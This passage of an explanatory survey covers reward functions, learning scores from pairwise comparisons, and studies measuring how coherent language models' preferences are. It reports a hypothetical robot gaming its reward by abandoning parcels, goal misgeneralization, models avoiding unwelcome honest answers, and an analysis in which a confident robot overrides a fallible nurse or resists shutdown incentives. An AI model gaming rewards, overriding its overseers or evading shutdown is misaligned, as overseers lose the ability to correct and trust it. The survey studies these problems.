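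Memory doesn't help with goals that violate the original four axioms, such as having the robot deliver as many parcels as possible while causing no more than one complaint a day on average.

| Plan | Expected parcels | Expected complaints | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Drive fast | 10 | 2 | No |
| Toss a coin: drive slowly or stay in the dock | 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay in the dock | 5 | 1 | Yes |

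Driving slowly is better because driving fast breaks the limit. But if the robot has an even chance of staying in the dock under either plan, the fast plan becomes better. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can fall outside Sutton's claim. The designer could replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each complaint, but the robot would then cause extra complaints whenever the parcels were worth more than the penalty.

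Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small simulated environments and, in nearly every setting, found some that no Markov reward could express. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that there isn't one. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task can be expressible in each of two buildings even though no single reward function works in both. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) also notes that a preference relation doesn't determine a reward function without further commitments, such as a choice of discount.

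None of this helps with the abandoned parcels, because a reward of 1 for each logged delivery is Markov and satisfies all five axioms. The theorem guarantees that a coherent goal has a reward function, but the designer still has to find the right one.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge which of two results is better than to give each a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, relies on this. People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a score that predicts their answers, and training then uses that score as the reward. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

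P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

Here r(i) is the score of i. The chance of preferring i to j depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if i is ahead by 1, and 88% if i is ahead by 2. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded answers most probable.

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change how the actions rank. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a case in which we can even add a different constant in each context without changing the rankings within it. For example, suppose people compare the robot's ways of working on the ward only with each other, and do the same for the lab. We can't tell from their answers whether it is better for the robot to be on the ward or in the lab, which matters if the robot can choose where to go.

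The model also can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so each score would have to exceed the next by log 2, or about 0.69. Over the whole cycle, A's score would have to exceed itself by about 2.08. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that in general, scores can match the answers exactly only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle.

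The best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts that each wins half the time. People who answered by tossing a coin would produce the same scores, so the pattern is lost. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes the same problem in a symmetric game between three players.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also rank one option above another that beats it in most comparisons. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majorities don't form a cycle, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that in such cases some set of scores agrees with every majority. But the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because it ranks options by total wins when people compare each pair equally often. With 100 comparisons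 of each pair, B has 40 + 88 = 128 wins and A has 60 + 60 = 120.

Xing traces such cases to limited attention. Perhaps C is obviously worse than B, but its flaws compared with A are hard to notice. A nearly even split can therefore mean either that two answers are about equally good or that people missed a large difference between them. We can't find out which by collecting more judgments of the same kind.

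The cyclic part of people's choices may be small in practice. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant, but a single score loses very little information here. Xing also warns that combining votes from different people on different questions can itself create cycles.

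### Doing without a transitive score

One way to keep the cycles is to fit them separately. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log odds into a part that follows a consistent ranking and a cyclic part. This preserves the pattern among A, B and C, but an agent still has to choose among them.

Nash learning from human feedback does give the agent a way to choose. It sets up a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing answers that people prefer to the other's. In equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. For the cycle, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each, since any single option then wins half its comparisons against the mixture. This doesn't identify a best option, but there may not be one. In Xing's example, the equilibrium is always to choose A, which beats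 both of the others, so this method avoids the Bradley–Terry reversal.

These methods matter more when the answers come from people who disagree. Rawat reports a result by Ge and colleagues that, when scores are weighted sums of an option's features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Rawat also cites a proof by Gölz and colleagues that fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to varied preferences makes some loss of welfare unavoidable, whereas Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee.

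### What forced choices leave out

Most of these comparisons require people to pick one of the two options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons why someone might be unable to. One is that they don't care, as most people wouldn't if a runaway trolley were going to hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The other is a preference gap, where they may care a great deal and still have no answer, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. A person forced to choose might pick each option half the time in both cases. The fit would then give the two options equal scores, treating the preference gap as a tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward, like a single utility function, can't represent such a gap.

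Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 interviews in which people had to decide who should receive a kidney. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

They also show that comparing cases one at a time can hide a priority completely. Suppose someone cares mostly about sharing benefits equally between two people, and slightly about favouring the one who is a relative. Equality favours neither person in any single case because, as with the red and blue boxes, the right choice depends on what happens in the other cases. Only the slight preference for the relative affects the answers, so the fitted rule gives everything to the relative.

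### Limiting the damage from a wrong score

A fitted score will be too high for some options and too low for others, and an agent that maximises it will tend to choose options whose scores are too high. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model's behaviour before this stage of training. According to Rawat, the best policy under this penalty is

new probability of an option ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ),

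where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot originally abandoned parcels 1% of the time, and its scores are the logged deliveries, 12 for abandoning parcels and 8 for careful work. With λ = 4, it will abandon parcels 2.7% of the time. With λ = 1, this rises to 36%, and with λ = 0.5, to 97%. The penalty limits how far the robot exploits the mistake without correcting it. A strong penalty would hold the robot back in the same way if the score were right.

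### The reward need not become the agent's goal

So far we have assumed that the robot wants whatever its designers reward. Levine warns that this is often false, especially when the agent works in conditions that differ from its training. Training changes an agent in ways that raise its reward, but two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training earn the same reward, so training can't select between them on that basis.

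For example, suppose that in the building where the robot trains, a blue line on the floor always leads to the ward. A robot whose goal is to reach the ward and a robot whose goal is to follow blue lines will earn the same reward there. If the hospital moves them to a building where the blue line leads to the laundry, only the first will deliver the medicine. The reward function was correct, but training could have produced either robot. Levine cites an essay by Turner and experiments by Langosco and colleagues on this problem, and thinks a theory that predicted an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

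A flawed reward can also be harmless. If the robot never tries abandoning a parcel during training, it never learns that doing so earns more reward, and it may learn to work carefully instead.

Checking which goal an agent has is difficult because its choices also depend on its beliefs. A robot that recharges before delivering might value "late" at 8 and think there is a 70% chance that the charge would last, or value "late" at 6 and put the chance at 50%. If we know the utilities, we can work out the beliefs. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the robot should switch from recharging to delivering when it thinks the chance reaches 80%. If it switches when its battery meter reads 55%, it must take that reading to mean an 80% chance. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this into a method for recovering a capable agent's model of its environment. But the method requires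 the utilities, which we usually don't know for a trained system.

### Keeping the agent unsure of the score

Another response is to build an agent that is uncertain which score is right. Suppose the parcel robot assigns a 50% probability to the hospital caring about logged parcels and 50% to it caring about received parcels. Careful work then has an expected score of 8, and abandoning parcels has 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, so the robot works carefully. If it became more than 60% confident that the hospital cared about logged parcels, the robot would abandon parcels. So the uncertainty helps only if the robot considers the right score and gives it a high enough probability.

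Uncertainty is more useful if the robot can ask someone. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which only the person knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version in which the robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

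Suppose the action would be worth 10 to a nurse if it is a good idea and −10 if it is a bad one. The table gives the robot's expected score for each choice.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer to a nurse who is always right | Defer to a nurse who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

A robot should defer to a nurse who is always right. It should also defer to a nurse who makes mistakes if it is unsure, but override that nurse if it is confident. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person. It will stay under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A system that learns a single best estimate of each score doesn't meet this condition.

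Someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look less than fully rational to the robot, which gives it less reason to defer to them. They conclude that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences, so that it can recognise "I can't compare these" as an answer.

For shutdown, they go further and propose ranking options first by whether the robot obeys an instruction to shut down, using the value of its task only to break ties. Adding a bonus for obedience wouldn't guarantee that the robot obeys. If the bonus were 100, the robot would disobey whenever a task was worth more than 100, and a larger bonus would only raise that threshold. The proposed preferences violate continuity, like those of the robot that wouldn't accept any risk of being stranded. Thornley's proposal, by contrast,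 relies on gaps in preference between runs of different lengths.

This priority prevents the robot from trading obedience for deliveries, but it seems too strong if the robot is uncertain, because the robot would then have to give up all its deliveries to slightly reduce a tiny chance of failing to shut down. A designer would probably have to apply the priority only to clear cases of disobedience, and decide which cases are clear.

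### Should preferences be the target?

All of these methods try to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong target. They object to what they call "preferentist" assumptions, including that people roughly maximise a utility function and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

Part of their case is that the Bradley–Terry model of human choice treats people's mistakes as random noise around a true score, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving losses too much weight. If we allow for any kind of mistake, people's choices no longer reveal their preferences. Someone who always picks tea over coffee might like tea better, or might like coffee better and always choose what they like less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that we can't exclude absurd explanations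 like the second just by favouring simple ones.

They also argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that a preference captures only the end result of someone's reasoning. Suppose two nurses both want the robot to visit the children's ward first, one because the patients there are sicker and the other because the ward is closer. Their comparisons are identical until the ward moves to another floor, and a score fitted to the earlier comparisons can't predict that the nurses will then disagree.

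People's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, and expected utility theory doesn't assess whether any of them are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning a system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They argue that the people the system affects should negotiate these standards. They still accept learning a reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another.

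Defenders of preferences have several replies. Bowling and colleagues answer the point about human irrationality by separating people's goals from their behaviour, since someone can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to infer the goal from the behaviour. Flanigan and Si keep comparisons as a tool, but suggest also asking people directly about their priorities and using those priorities to interpret the comparisons. This would deal with much of the complaint about missing reasons. Benavoli and colleagues keep preferences as the target but drop the requirement that they be complete.

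A standard for a role also has to guide choices. Suppose the hospital agrees that its robot should deliver promptly and avoid waking patients. When the robot can't do both, someone has to judge which matters more. If those judgements obey the axioms, we can represent them with a utility function, and if they leave some conflicts unresolved, we can use a set of utility functions. The proposal therefore seems to change where the score comes from more than its form. That change is still important, because a negotiated standard would almost certainly count a parcel as delivered only once the ward had it, although the hospital would still need a way to check.

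## How coherent are the preferences of current AI systems?

Training may give a language model preferences even though nobody writes a utility function for it. Researchers look for these preferences by asking the model to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question presented two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, counted how often the model chose each outcome, and fitted utilities to these frequencies. In their formula, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ:

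P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. They also sampled outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles in the models' preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these trios were cyclic, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

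They then compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even for lotteries without stated probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates winning. This is better evidence that the models' preferences fit expected utility than the lack of cycles, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without valuing lotteries at the average utility of their outcomes.

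Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. That inference is weak, because a model forced to choose has to pick one of the options even when it has no preference between them.

### Strengthening one option

Utilities that fit a fixed list of outcomes might not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took statements from the same list and made one feature of each stronger or weaker. This produced seven-step "ladders", with the original statement in the middle and a more desirable version at each step up. On a ladder about a recession, the recession might become milder at each step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 that passed several checks, including that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked the steps in the intended order.

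Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of each ladder with 30 unrelated statements, asking each model about each pair 20 times. Pairing a ladder with a comparison statement gave a curve of seven win rates, and each model produced 3,000 curves. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. They call a curve that meets this condition strictly monotone.

| Model | Strictly monotone curves, reasoning off | Strictly monotone curves, reasoning on |
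|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size did. Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it, and Mini beat the full model in both columns. But reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The claim that reasoning matters more than scale therefore depends mostly on one family of models.

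When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher, better step 97% of the time on average. So if a model chooses step 4 over an unrelated statement and that statement over step 5, its preferences probably form a cycle, because it would also choose step 5 over step 4.

Most failures may be milder than this. If the win rate drops from 90% at step 4 to 85% at step 5, the curve fails the test, but the model still prefers both steps to the comparison statement. Each curve can also drop at any of six steps. If drops were independent, GPT-5.4's 58.6% pass rate would mean about 91% of single steps passed, and Opus's 80.1% would mean about 96% did. A model could therefore fail many of these tests and still have very few cycles of the kind Mazeika and colleagues counted.

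In another respect the test is too easy, because a completely flat curve passes. The curves for Opus were nearly flat on average. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend across the steps, the lowest share of any model. A flat curve can be reasonable, since someone who cares far more about saving a species than about owning a car will choose the species however good the car is. But part of Opus's high score may come from comparisons in which the changes didn't affect its choices.

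The opposite happened with the base version of GLM-4.5, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Only 10.1% of its curves were strictly monotone, yet a steady trend fitted its win rates as closely as those of almost any other model, so most of the drops in its curves must have been small.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on life and species. They suggest this is because the training data contain more disagreement about the first two. But they used only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the pattern could easily be due to the particular statements they chose.

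### One noisy ranking or several?

We can use win rates to test whether a model has a single ranking but makes random mistakes. Suppose it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, the higher of the two rates. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than having no cycles. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would violate it, even though its majority choices would still rank A first and C last.

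*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and dataset tested, including moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The violations were too large to come from a single ranking with this kind of noise, and the proposed explanation is that models have several rankings.

This doesn't refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because the formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 1.2 and a spread of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose A over B 53% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 65% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though each option has a single average utility. To tell whether a model has several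 rankings or one unevenly noisy ranking, we would have to compare how well each explanation predicts new choices.

### Moral choices and the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They used six sets of short stories, ranging from the most severe violations to the least, and presented each set in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before it did any reasoning.

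They checked each set against three standards:

- In 60% of the sets, one ranking of the seven principles agreed with the more probable answer for every pair.
- In 13%, one ranking did this with a probability of at least 90% for every pair.
- In 22%, the probabilities could have come from a model that switches between several rankings, each of them transitive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six.

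The 60% pass rate is less damaging than it sounds, because seven principles form 35 trios and a single cyclic trio makes the whole set fail. A model that chose at random between each pair of principles would pass about once in 400 attempts. If cycles occurred independently, a 40% failure rate would require only about 1.5% of trios to be cyclic, which is not far from the rate Mazeika and colleagues found.

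The effect of presentation order is more troubling, because a model might reasonably rank the principles differently for severe and mild violations, but the order in which the violations are presented shouldn't matter. Reversing that order changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second least bad in the reversed order.

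Averaging can hide this problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. These four rankings were nearly the same and resembled the typical human one. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the model's individual sets.

A small example shows how averaging can create a ranking from two cycles.

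| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order in which the options were presented. This makes sense if a model just tends to pick the first option, because averaging cancels out that tendency. But the resulting utilities describe the average of many answers, whereas a user usually gets one answer to a question with the options in one order.

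### Choices between investments

Models are much more coherent when the options are simple and numerical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk, measured as the standard deviation of the return. The models answered with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Buchanan and Foster repeated the questions with the options swapped to cancel out any effect of position.

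Every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk. For 11 of the 12 models, at least 95.7% of the trios that could be scored were transitive. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%. A simple utility function also described the choices fairly well:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. These differences affect which investment a model picks. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 35%. With GPT-4o's estimated β of 0.007, the first is worth about 5.0 and the second about 2.4. With GPT-4o Mini's estimated β of 0.004, they are worth about 5.5 and 6.5, so GPT-4o Mini should choose the riskier investment.

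The models were much less consistent about details that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same investment, nine of the 12 models nearly always chose the same letter. This is harmless in itself, but it shows how strongly labels and their positions can influence a choice when nothing else does.

Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, 1 means that the odds between the original two stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. (This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.)

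Even a large change in the odds may not affect the choice. If a model favours one investment by 1,000 to 1, dividing the odds by 15 still leaves that investment favoured by about 67 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't. Indecisive models also score better on this scale because they have less strength of preference to lose. Llama 3.1 8B responded least to differences between investments, and Gemma 4 responded most.

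Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They aimed for a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, in one version and 0.0045 in another. On investments the models had not seen in training, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 respectively. Training also made the models treat identical investments almost equally. A developer can therefore specify a utility function for a narrow kind of choice and check that the model follows it. It remains unclear whether the attitude would carry over to other kinds of decision, or to choices that the model reasons about first.

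### Reasoning and repeated runs

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that models that reasoned before answering obeyed them more often. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B also came close to maximising expected money, which would mean, for example, taking a 10% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $5.

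They then tried to induce emotions in the models, either through the prompt or by altering their internal activity. Both methods made the models slightly less likely to satisfy the axioms. Prompting for even mild fear also stopped the models from gambling at all. This isn't necessarily incoherent, since an agent that always refuses to gamble can satisfy the axioms. But it shows that preferences measured with one prompt may not hold under another.

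Hägele and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. They gave models the same science questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each and measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, but the difference remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but often higher error-incoherence on the hardest.

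These results concern run-to-run consistency, not preference coherence. Error-incoherence can be calculated only for questions that have a correct answer, and whether a pet parrot is better than a kayak is not such a question. If a model gives a different wrong answer to a chemistry question each time, its errors are inconsistent, but we learn nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Finding a preference cycle requires comparing a model's answers to different questions.

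The findings on reasoning don't directly conflict either, because Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning by models that all reasoned. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly.

If a model wavers between answers and a researcher asks about each pair of options only once, some trios of options will be cyclic by chance, which can make the model's preferences look incoherent. Repeating the questions solves this, but the researcher then has to average the answers, which can hide real cycles.

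### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model could choose coherently between descriptions of outcomes without doing anything to bring about the ones it chooses. As a first step beyond "A or B" questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open ones, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

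Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, went further and required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues regard these choices as having real consequences for the models, but the only consequence is having to do the chosen task. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model would make an effort to get something it prefers.

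Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving the lives of people and animals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best.

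For each task, a model wrote one version with an outcome from the top third of its ranking at stake and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two versions without knowing which outcome had been promised for each. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
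|---|---|
| A more preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Direct appeals to effort improved the models' work, so they were capable of better. Outcomes further apart in utility didn't produce a larger difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no more effect than a competition with nothing at stake.

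One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the offer. An expected utility maximiser that thought the sponsor almost certainly wouldn't pay would have little reason to try harder. The models did respond to the stakes, since harmful outcomes made their work worse. But training may have taught them to avoid helping with anything harmful, whether or not they expected the harm to happen. A test in which the model could see the outcomes being delivered would help to settle this.

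On current evidence, the fitted utilities describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, and we can't assume that the models work towards the outcomes they rank highly. Whether preferences predict behaviour may depend on the kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice is much more like answering "A or B" than writing a good essay is.

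### Does coherence increase with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and Wang and colleagues found the same for preferences among tasks that the models had to perform. When models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. They also had stronger preferences.

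Part of this trend comes from position bias. Wang and colleagues put each option first or second at random, so a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing at random, and about a quarter of its trios will be cyclic. Several of the weaker models had a strong position bias. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For a second set of tasks, drawn from various occupations, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

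Wang and colleagues prefer the results with every model included, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model's choices. But to find out whether capable models have more orderly values, it is better to remove the position bias first, and doing so weakens the evidence that they do.

Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend, but their test was harder, because a model can avoid cycles among very different outcomes and still respond inconsistently when one outcome improves slightly. The lack of a trend within the GPT-5.4 family is also only weak evidence about scale. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this could make the small models more coherent.

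The newest models whose preferences these studies measured are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released more capable models, including GPT-5.5, which helped check the ladders. If preference cycles keep getting rarer, these newer models should have very few among clearly different outcomes. The studies give much less reason to expect that small improvements, the order of the options or irrelevant alternatives will stop causing inconsistencies.
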